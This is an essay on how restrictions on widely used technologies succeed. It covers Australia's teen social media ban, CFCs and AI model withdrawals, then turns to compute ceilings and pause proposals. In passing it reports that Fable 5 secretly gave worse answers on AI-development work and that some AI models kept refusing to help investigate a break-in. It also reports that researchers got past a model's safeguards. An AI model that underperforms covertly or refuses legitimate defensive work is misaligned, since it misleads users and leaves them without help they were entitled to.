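The platforms did not persuade Parliament to reject Australia's under-16 social media ban, but they could weaken it by doing little to enforce it. Parliament responded with a law, which received assent on 11 September, that gave the regulator more power to demand information and doubled the maximum fine to A$99m (Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push*). In October the government announced that it would sue the companies behind five platforms, according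 to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026).

Reddit and a libertarian group, the Digital Freedom Project, asked the High Court to strike down Australia's social media ban for teenagers. The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* reports that the judges finished hearing the case on 4 November without ruling. The government's lawyer told them it was unclear whether age-checking technology was too weak or the platforms had failed to use it.

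The law survived most of its first year and became stricter, but the evidence so far, which comes from the first three months, shows only a small change in what children do. Louise Holly, a digital health researcher at the University of Geneva, told Internazionale that it was unrealistic to expect an immediate turning point (*I divieti contro i social media funzionano?*, 2026).

### Did it pass because children can't vote?

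The teenagers who would lose their accounts mostly disliked the ban. In a survey of more than 17,000 Australian teenagers reported by DW, 75 per cent said they would try to get round it and 9 per cent thought it was a good idea. Adults were much more supportive, and a YouGov poll found that 77 per cent of Australians backed the ban. BusinessWorld reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was seeking parents' support before an election. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 102 votes to 13.

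Parliament could have restricted addictive features for everyone, but it chose an age limit that affected almost nobody who could vote, so voters could support the ban without giving up their own accounts. If adults had stood to lose their accounts too, the vote would surely have been closer.

The children also had trouble organising. Two 15-year-olds joined the Digital Freedom Project's lawsuit but had to be dropped as plaintiffs because they might have been liable for costs, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*. One of them, Noah Jones, had turned 16 by the time of the hearing, so the ban no longer applied to him. The restricted group loses its oldest and most articulate members this way every year, and ten-year-olds replace them.

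Children's lack of votes may explain why banning them from social media carried little political risk, but it doesn't explain why Parliament did so in 2024, because children couldn't vote in 2010 or 2020 either. Parents had become more worried, and some had lost children. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* describes Wayne Holdsworth, whose son killed himself after a criminal tricked him into sharing an intimate photograph and then sent it to his friends and family. Holdsworth has since spoken at more than 100 schools. Parents like him were voting for what they thought was good for their children, so the children's interests were at least partly represented.

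Speed may have mattered too. The Senate passed the bill by 34 votes to 19 a week after the government introduced it (InnovationAus' *Australia gets world-first social media age ban*). Almost everyone who made a submission to the Senate committee complained about the very short consultation (Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*). Many academics, children's rights campaigners and civil society groups opposed the ban (University of Sydney's *Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Restrictions and the Policy Cycle*), but they had little time to change anyone's mind.

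All fifty American states have introduced measures on children's use of social media or other platforms, and many of these have run into legal obstacles or lost in court, according to Internazionale. Children can still have rights even though they cannot vote, and a company that challenges such a measure for its own reasons may end up defending children who could not have afforded to bring the case themselves.

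### Substitutes, money and time

| Restriction | Best substitute | Who received money | Time to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | New chemicals and other propellants | Poorer countries | About 8 years in richer countries, 22 in poorer ones |
| Engineered crops in Europe | Ordinary seed | Nobody | None, but existing approvals mostly stayed |
| TikTok in the United States | Rival video apps, or the same app under new owners | ByteDance's sellers, through the deal | 9 months in law, 21 in practice |
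| Social media for Australian children | Messaging, games and viewing without an account | Nobody | 1 year |

Substitutes mattered in every case, but a substitute that serves users may not help the company. The eSafety Commissioner found that Australian children used messaging apps and games more often after the ban. These can replace Instagram for a teenager, but Instagram still loses a customer. DuPont had a reason to support the treaty because it could sell the replacement for its own product, whereas Instagram's owner, Meta, has no such reason to support an age limit. A reader of *What does it take to ban a thing?* asked whether any hugely profitable technology had ever been held back without an alternative that offered at least 90 per cent of its value, and none of these four cases is a clear example.

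Only the CFC treaty used public money to pay those who had to switch. Compensation seems most useful when someone can make a restriction fail by refusing to join, as China and India could have done. Australia could impose its restriction without teenagers' agreement, so it didn't need to pay them.

Time reduces the switching cost $C$, because equipment wears out anyway. Suppose machines that cost $K$ last $L$ years and lose value steadily, and that their owners have machines of every age. If a government gives $T$ years' notice of a ban, and owners replace worn-out machines with the new kind in the meantime, the average loss per machine is

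$$\frac{K}{2}\left(1-\frac{T}{L}\right)^2.$$

An immediate ban on machines that last 15 years costs their owners half the purchase price on average, while ten years' notice cuts the loss to about 6 per cent. But notice helps only if owners can buy a permitted replacement and believe the deadline will be enforced. After Trump had postponed the TikTok deadline several times, ByteDance had little reason to expect him to enforce the next one.

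Harm is easier to act on when people can see it. The hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, discovered in 1985, gave the public something to picture, and anyone could understand what had happened to Holdsworth's son. The case against TikTok, by contrast, rested largely on secret intelligence and on what China might do in future, and public support for a ban declined.

However, a technology can be restricted even when its harm is not well established. Barnes and colleagues describe the evidence that social media damages adolescents as largely correlational and often weak, and researchers have not shown that the engineered crops of the 1990s made anyone ill. Fear of harm can therefore overcome opposition from those who already benefit from a technology, even when the restriction later turns out to have been unnecessary.

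### Were these restrictions too late?

Defenders of the beneficiary explanation can reply that the successes came late, after much of the damage was done. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, and CFCs last so long in the air that the delay still matters. The share of a gas left after $t$ years is $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is its average lifetime in years. One of the main CFCs has a lifetime of about 100 years, so about 61 per cent of what a spray can released in 1980 will still be in the air in 2030. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

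This reply has some merit. People who already benefited from the technology made governments wait, negotiate and grant exemptions, though they did not make a restriction impossible. If the harm had been sudden or irreversible, thirteen years might have been too long. The aerosol ban came sooner than the treaty, and it covered the use that people could most easily give up.

Nobody knew enough to ban CFCs earlier. Chemists developed them around 1930 to replace refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire, and for more than forty years they looked like an improvement. By the time anyone understood the danger, the industry was already established. This argument hardly applies to engineered crops in Europe, because nobody has shown that the crops already in use did the kind of damage their opponents feared.

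Australia's social media ban came after some 15-year-olds had gained hundreds of followers, but it can reach nine-year-olds before they open an account. Peter Malinauskas, the state premier whose plan led to the national law, told CBS News that part of the aim was to "get in early". The eSafety Commissioner found that parents of 10- to 12-year-olds felt less pressure than before to allow what other parents allowed, but did not find this change among parents of older children. If the change lasts, the law could work better as more children grow up under it, even if teenagers who already had accounts never leave.

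## Who depends on frontier AI, and do they resist restriction?

Having many users does not by itself protect a technology from restriction. Congress voted to ban TikTok even though the app had 170 million American users. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. Most of them pay nothing for it, and it is less clear how many would struggle without it.

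### A billion users and two million businesses

When OpenAI passed 1 billion active users, it said its models also reached more than two million businesses, according to CTV News. Earlier in 2026, it had reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and about 50 million subscribers, so roughly one user in 18 paid.

Businesses supplied over 40 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, and the company expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year. If two million businesses bring in as much as a billion people, the average business brings in 500 times as much as the average user. The average business would probably also lose more from a ban, since firms seldom pay that much for something they could easily do without.

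Most American firms don't use AI, though. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), reports that 22 per cent do, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. That figure doesn't measure how many of those firms depend on AI.

### What people would want to be paid

Economists can measure dependence more directly by asking how much someone would need to be paid to go without a product. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would need to give up generative AI for a month, and the average answer was $98. Writing in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025, they estimated that 82 million American users gained about $97bn a year from it, while the main AI companies took in about $7bn in the United States.

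The total is large, but comes to only about $1,200 a year per person. In an earlier survey, which Brynjolfsson and Collis ran with Felix Eggers in 2017, the median American wanted $17,530 a year to give up search engines and $8,414 to give up email. The real gap is probably wider, because the AI figure is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up. AI has improved a lot since these surveys, so people would probably want more to give it up now.

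Collis and Brynjolfsson were also asking about all generative AI products at once. Someone who loses one chatbot can switch to another, so $V - S$ in the earlier formula is much smaller for any single model. It might also be fairly small for a ban on only the most capable models, if last year's models stayed available.

For firms, the best evidence of dependence is how often they change supplier. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed business buyers in 2025 and found that 11 per cent had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. This could mean that firms were locked in or just satisfied, but they were not completely locked in, since Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had halved in under two years. Two-thirds of the firms had voluntarily replaced a particular model, which suggests that few depend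 on any one model for long, although they replaced it with a better one, which a ban would not offer them.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI must stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for training its models on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the authority's order disproportionate. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had added an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

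The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers who used GitHub, a site for sharing code. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting round internet blocks. Output may have recovered because programmers used those tools to reach ChatGPT, which would mean they depended on it, or because they went back to working without it, which would mean they did not depend on it much.

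Kreitmeir and Raschky's later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers was less favourable to ChatGPT. After Italy blocked the chatbot, less experienced programmers there produced more and better code for a while, whereas experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so hardly anyone can have reorganised their work around it. By early 2026, more than two million people a week were using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which can carry out whole tasks. A sudden block would probably disrupt these users much more.

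### GPT-4o goes twice

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. Users protested within hours, and OpenAI gave subscribers the old model back within days.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. They came from only 381 accounts. In about 13 per cent of the posts, users described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and in 27 per cent they described an attachment to it as a companion. One user, who treated the model as a partner in a creative business, called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business".

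A substitute has to be good at what people valued in the original. OpenAI considered GPT-5 the better model, so by its standards these users had lost nothing. But for someone who had confided in GPT-4o for a year, a cleverer model with a colder manner was a poor replacement.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since tried to build that warmth into newer models, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With roughly 900 million users, that would be about 900,000 people. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so those who did made up nearly 2 per cent of subscribers, a small share but much larger than OpenAI's figure suggests.

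The second protest was bigger, but it failed. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the retirement in February. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten each on average, and that number of accounts is less than 1 per cent of the number of people who were apparently still using the model every day. Posting on one website is a narrow measure of protest, but Mancur Olson would have expected such low participation even from people unusually attached to a product.

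Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28 per cent said nothing else was equivalent. Hardly any posts were mainly about alternatives. Wu takes this as a sign that users doubted the model could be replaced at all. Another possibility is that users who found a replacement stopped posting.

The outcomes in August and February seem to have differed because most users had moved to newer models in the six months between. Those who remained were too few to worry OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company also kept GPT-4o available to software developers. Businesses whose products ran on a fixed version of the model could carry on as before, so the people with the most money at stake had little reason to join the protest.

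### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations, for use in defending computer systems. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

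Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, supplied the evidence for restricting Fable 5, Anthropic's best product, even though it had billions of dollars at stake in the company's success. Before the order, Amazon researchers reported that they had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify weaknesses in software. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), Amazon's chief executive described the finding to senior officials himself.

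The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though few of them could have come to rely on it in three days.

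The loudest complaints came from cybersecurity professionals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban, which they wrote had "taken the best models away from defenders". Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports nearly 150 signatures.

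These executives still had good substitutes. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and aicentral's *Grounded* notes that software trying to reach Fable 5 got an error message pointing to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that several weaker models could find the same software weaknesses that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's test. Anthropic meant this to show that the ban prevented little harm, but it also implies that users lost little from the ban for that kind of work.

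Some of the signatories were probably defending benefits they expected from the models more than benefits they already had. They spoke up quickly because their profession was already organised, much as the biotechnology industry was when it defended research cloning.

### Did the complaints bring it back?

The government began to relent on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

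American companies and the government's own agencies regained access first, which fits the idea that organised beneficiaries get what they want. Security could explain the order just as well, because the government had had time to vet them. By the time Fable 5 returned to the public, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

Anthropic had its own reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would dislike the risk of officials switching off its models at will, as Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government gave up the ban but got some of what it wanted, as Anthropic promised it early access to some future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Users got back a slightly worse product, because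 the new filter blocks more harmless programming requests.

Foreign users, the ban's stated target, had little say in the American export order, though Europe and Britain could try to depend less on American models. Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI* quotes a European Commission spokesman saying that the episode showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and a British minister saying that access to AI was essential.

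| Withdrawal | Who acted | Who complained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | Salvini, among others | Back after four weeks, with privacy changes |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | Individual users | Back within days for subscribers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | Individual users, more loudly | Not reversed |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Anthropic, security executives | Controls lifted after 18 days, with new safeguards |

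Four episodes are too few to establish a rule, but in the one permanent withdrawal, the company wanted to retire the model. Unlike Uber's riders, GPT-4o's users campaigned against the only company that could have organised them.

### Objections to how it was done

Many of those who complained objected to how the restriction was imposed rather than to restriction itself. Lai found that users who described the loss of GPT-4o as forced on them were more likely to talk about their rights. The finding is based on word lists and can't show whether the feeling of being forced or the talk of rights came first, but it suggests that OpenAI's failure to give notice caused some of the anger.

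Fable 5 is another example from the days before the ban. Anthropic had designed the model to give worse answers, without telling the user, when it detected certain work on building advanced AI. Developers discovered this within hours, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called it "appalling". As aicentral recounts, the company apologised and promised to tell users whenever it was holding the model back, but it kept the restriction.

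In an August letter, five Democratic senators complained that the government's process was secret and unpredictable, and asked for a law with public standards (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, and said that the government "cannot be passive" about dangerous capabilities.

U.S. senators warned in their letter that customers might avoid building American models into important work if the government could remove those models without notice. If they are right, the threat of restriction alone slows dependence on American models, but it may also lead customers to depend on Chinese ones instead. The letter mentions a company that OpenAI's models had broken into during a test. The company used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models kept refusing to help.

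### Using AI and wanting rules for it

If users resisted restriction because they benefit from AI, support for regulation should have fallen as use spread. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development. By the November 2026 elections, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll.

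Neither figure separates people who use AI from people who don't, but the Gallup result limits how different the two groups can be. If a share $u$ of adults use AI, and every single non-user wants the rules, then the share of users who want them is at least

$$\frac{0.8-(1-u)}{u}.$$

With half of adults using AI, this comes to 60 per cent. Even on this extreme assumption, most users would support the rules as long as more than 40 per cent of adults used AI. But supporting rules is easier than supporting a ban, and the same people might answer differently if asked to give up their chatbot.

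People can also use something they wish did not exist. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez and Christopher Roth found this among American students in 2023. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. A programmer who uses AI because her colleagues do may want a lot of money to give it up alone, but not mind a ban that applied to everyone. Surveys of how much people would need to be paid to quit alone may therefore exaggerate how much they would oppose a ban.

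Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, contrasts AI with cryptocurrency, which only a small minority of Americans own but whose industry spent heavily on the 2024 elections with some success. AI was much more familiar, but in a poll for the public relations firm Edelman, only 17 per cent of Americans wanted it used more in everyday life. Familiarity seems to have made AI more controversial, and the industry could not count on its users the way Uber had.

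### What the companies bought in November

The largest group defending the industry in the 2026 elections was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections). Its donors gave $125m, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network wanted one light set of federal rules in place of state laws. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation.

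Industry money also supported stricter rules. Public First, which backs them, has its own network of committees, and Scripps News found that one had raised $80m, half of it from Anthropic.

| Network | Reported spending | Congressional candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54m | 48 | 41, with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | More than $63m | 17 | 10 |

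These figures, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, overstate Leading the Future's success. The group backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

The network's best-known success came in a Democratic primary in New York in June, when Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, lost his bid for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8m against him, but Public First spent $15m supporting him. Bores might well have lost without the industry's opposition, since Weigel had reported months earlier that he was not close to being the front-runner when the industry first attacked him, and that the attack had boosted his campaign.

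In South Carolina the network and a closely linked committee supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Spending on her was more than $4.1m according to NDTV Profit, and $4.8m according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Democrats did well across the country that night, so her defeat can't be blamed only on her backers. Still, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes several Democrats who won after campaigning against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

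Both networks had become less active by then. By late October they had put $50.7m into primaries, but only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The Intercept concluded that the industry had pulled back once it saw how the public felt. Leading the Future's explanation was that money does more in primaries, where candidates are less well known.

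Some of its donors became reluctant to give more. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25m after OpenAI's employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. As Olson would have expected, a few rich companies and investors raised the money easily. But they disagreed about how to use it, and Anthropic was funding the opposing side.

Neither network was campaigning for or against a ban on frontier AI. Anthropic gave money to support rules it could follow while staying in business, so we can't tell from the election how the companies would respond to a threat to their business, though they would presumably be more united.

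The money didn't reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2m on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. The network's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the industry can block a federal law with the support of only 41 senators. But the federal framework it wants in place of state laws would also need 60 votes.

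## Can the next frontier models be restricted before anyone depends on them?

A government could ban companies from training models more powerful than today's while letting people keep using existing ones. This would be an anticipatory restriction, even though more than a billion people use AI, because it would apply only to systems that do not exist yet. Nobody would lose a model they already use. By contrast, when Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could say exactly what they had lost.

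People who hope to gain from an untrained model also have little evidence to show politicians. AI Impacts points out that policymakers do not know whether the next model will bring the growth or the cures its developer promises. They have only the promises, which sound much like the hype around other new technologies.

A developer also loses more from a ban that comes later. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company expects a new model to earn $8bn and must first spend $5bn on training it. A rule that stops the training costs the company $3bn in profit. If the rule comes after the training, the $5bn is already spent, and keeping the model off the market costs the full $8bn. So the company has much more reason to fight a ban on release than a ban on training, even before the model has any users. The physicist Aguirre (2024) warned in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* that once a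 company has built a system at great expense, there will be "enormous pressure to use or deploy it".

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give another reason to act before training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They argue that if a model that could cause a catastrophe already exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how companies train new ones. Controls on running the model would directly affect its users.

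### Ceilings on computation

Developers measure the size of a training run in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. More operations have generally produced more capable models, and large runs need thousands of expensive chips that only a few firms can make. A limit on operations is therefore a practical substitute for a limit on capability.

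In March 2023 an open letter, which Sen. Sanders's office (2026) quotes in a draft bill, asked laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Those models had no users, but companies trained them anyway. Evidently, a lack of users is not enough to stop training when nobody with the power to stop it wants to.

Aguirre proposed a legal ceiling of around $10^{25}$ operations. The American government would first ask companies to stop larger runs, then make them register any run above a hundredth of the limit. Manufacturers would build their chips so that large clusters needed regular permission from a remote custodian to keep working. A treaty would later give a United Nations agency the same powers everywhere. Aguirre thought people would lose little under the ceiling, because they had barely begun to use models of GPT-4's generation, and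 many of the best specialised systems are tiny by comparison. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

Others have since proposed their own versions. The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines the technical methods into a "Compute Pause Button". In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill in Congress that would set a ceiling. The table compares their bill with two of the other proposals and with an earlier Sanders bill, which would restrict data centres instead.

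| Proposal | Limit | Existing systems | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | About $10^{25}$ operations per model, and a cap on running speed | Stay in use, if slow enough | An agency may raise or lower the limit |
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ operations, with supervision from $10^{22}$ | Stay in use, on monitored chips | When experts agree that superintelligence can be made safe, among other conditions |
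| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause at $10^{25}$ operations, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | No further training or modification | The pause ends when a new department is staffed and has issued rules |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | No new or upgraded AI data centres above 20 megawatts | Existing centres keep running | When Congress has passed laws that meet a list of conditions |

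Aguirre later raised his proposed ceiling a hundredfold, to $10^{27}$ operations, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Whatever his reasons, a ceiling that spares existing models has to rise as models grow. Such a rule would restrict models before anyone depends on them in whatever year a government adopts it, but each year it would permit larger ones.

### What would today's users lose?

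People who use existing models would still lose something under a ceiling on training. Many business customers move to a newer model within a year, so they evidently count on getting better ones. They don't benefit from the next model yet, but unlike patients waiting for a cure, they already have contracts with the firm that would make it.

A model also becomes outdated because its knowledge stops at the date of its training, and its developer keeps retraining it a little to fix faults. In a hostile opinion piece, *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, Heffernan (2026) reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid even fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small set of examples, for any system above the threshold. A company that already relies on fine-tuning to adapt a model to its own work would then lose that ability. A developer might also be unable to fix a newly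 discovered security hole by retraining the model.

Better software would make up for part of the loss. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a capability that takes $C$ operations today would fit under a ceiling of $L$ after

$$\frac{\ln(C/L)}{\ln 3} \text{ years.}$$

For a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations and a ceiling of $10^{24}$, this is about 4.2 years. Users would keep getting better models, which would make the ceiling easier to accept, but it would only delay the models it was meant to prevent.

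Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. But a ban would close the field these people have built their careers in, which is what researchers have resisted most in the past. Many of them work for companies, so a government can't stop them simply by withholding grants.

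Their agreement would also require anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to universities and firms that never meant to train a frontier model.

Some current employees of AI companies support a ban on artificial superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names two who endorsed the bill, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. Scholz, who said he was not speaking for his employer, thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Like the geneticists who called for a pause in 1974, they are asking for a limit on their own field, but they don't run their companies.

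### Every model helps pay for the next

Matthijs Maas, whose survey of abandoned technologies predates ChatGPT, found that restraint was more likely when development took a long time, the reward was uncertain and nobody could make money before the work was finished. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work. He wrote in Verfassungsblog that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI.

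Sterile seeds fitted his description quite well, since Monsanto had no revenue from them to lose. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model while they train the next one. The next model may have no users, but the company that wants to build it has customers, revenue and lobbyists from earlier models.

Maas also listed public aversion among his conditions, and aversion to AI has become widespread since 2022. The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* reports that 71 per cent of Americans oppose building data centres for AI, including majorities of both parties' supporters.

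Investors have already paid for some of what the next models will need. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725bn of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That figure overstates what a training ceiling would cost them, because data centres also run existing models. If, to use invented figures again, a data centre would earn $2bn a year with new models and $1.5bn without them, a ceiling would cost its owner $0.5bn a year, however much the building cost.

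Shareholders may still feel that they are losing something they own, because share prices already include the profits investors expect from future models. UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers* reports that worries about new restrictions contributed to a large sell-off of AI shares after the November 2026 elections. Trading in expected profits gives people a stake in a technology before it exists, a stake that nobody had in human reproductive cloning.

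Developers also start to benefit from a model before they release it, because they use it themselves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. This self-reported figure does not separate released models from unreleased ones. But if engineers come to rely on a new model before its release, a rule that applies at release would restrict something the developer already depends on. The Sanders and Casar bill is meant to apply at this earlier stage. Casar said it targets the process by which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

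### Would only a bad pause pass?

In *Press Play To Continue*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that even people who fear an AI catastrophe should oppose a pause. He thinks AI is in better hands than anyone could reasonably have expected. Several private companies lead the field and have to please customers, democracies control most of the supply chain, and progress depends on huge data centres that governments can track. A pause would put these advantages at risk, because nobody knows who would lead the field when development resumed.

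He then asks which kind of pause could become law. A pause appeals to the left of the Democratic Party and to some populist Republicans, but both groups put off the moderates whose votes would decide the matter. To win, its supporters would need everyone who dislikes AI, including people worried about jobs, electricity bills and the power of big companies. These groups have larger lobbies than the people worried about catastrophe, so they would settle the details. The resulting law might restrict what companies release but not what they develop internally, or stop American construction without controlling exports.

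The politicians involved would also want a victory before the next presidential election, and a treaty would take much longer. Leicht expects them to pass a domestic pause and leave the treaty for later. The chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, perhaps to countries where voters have no say over AI.

Some supporters of a halt accept much of this. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would buy only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by America and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Unlike Leicht, they think a treaty is possible, because other countries would follow if America and China led, whether out of fear of superintelligence, for access to AI infrastructure or under the threat of sanctions. But they concede the political will does not yet exist. Leicht replies that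 America has lost much of its influence over its allies, and that a single country could spoil the treaty by offering itself as a haven.

History supports Leicht's argument less than one might expect. AI Impacts argues that when regulation stifles a centre of innovation, the work usually doesn't move to another country, because such centres are hard to build. American rules on nuclear power seem to have slowed research worldwide, and countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. But AI Impacts concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely and that anyone can copy a finished system. China's AI companies are a more serious problem for its argument because they already exist, so no one would have to move there to continue the work.

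A treaty would also be easier to enforce in the near future than later, which is a reason to act early that is unrelated to beneficiaries. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research suggesting that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100 chips) but may miss smaller ones. As better software lets people train dangerous models on fewer chips, inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites, and more countries and companies could break the rules.

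### The campaign against data centres

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders introduced in March 2026 and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez brought to the House in June, is a good test of Leicht's predictions. According to Heffernan, construction could restart only after Congress required federal approval of new AI products, shared AI's gains with workers, protected electricity customers and the environment, gave each community a veto and guaranteed union jobs. Only the first condition has much to do with catastrophe, as Leicht expected of a coalition that has to please everyone. But the bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, so its sponsors did not ignore the rest of the world.

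Leicht's prediction of how other Democrats would react was less accurate. When he wrote, moderate senators were calling the bill "idiocy". In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and two weeks later leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

They still lack the votes. Democrats will have at least 54 senators, but most bills need 60, and President Trump would probably veto this one. He told the United Nations in September that America would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". The superintelligence bill is further behind, since neither chamber had held a hearing on it by early November.

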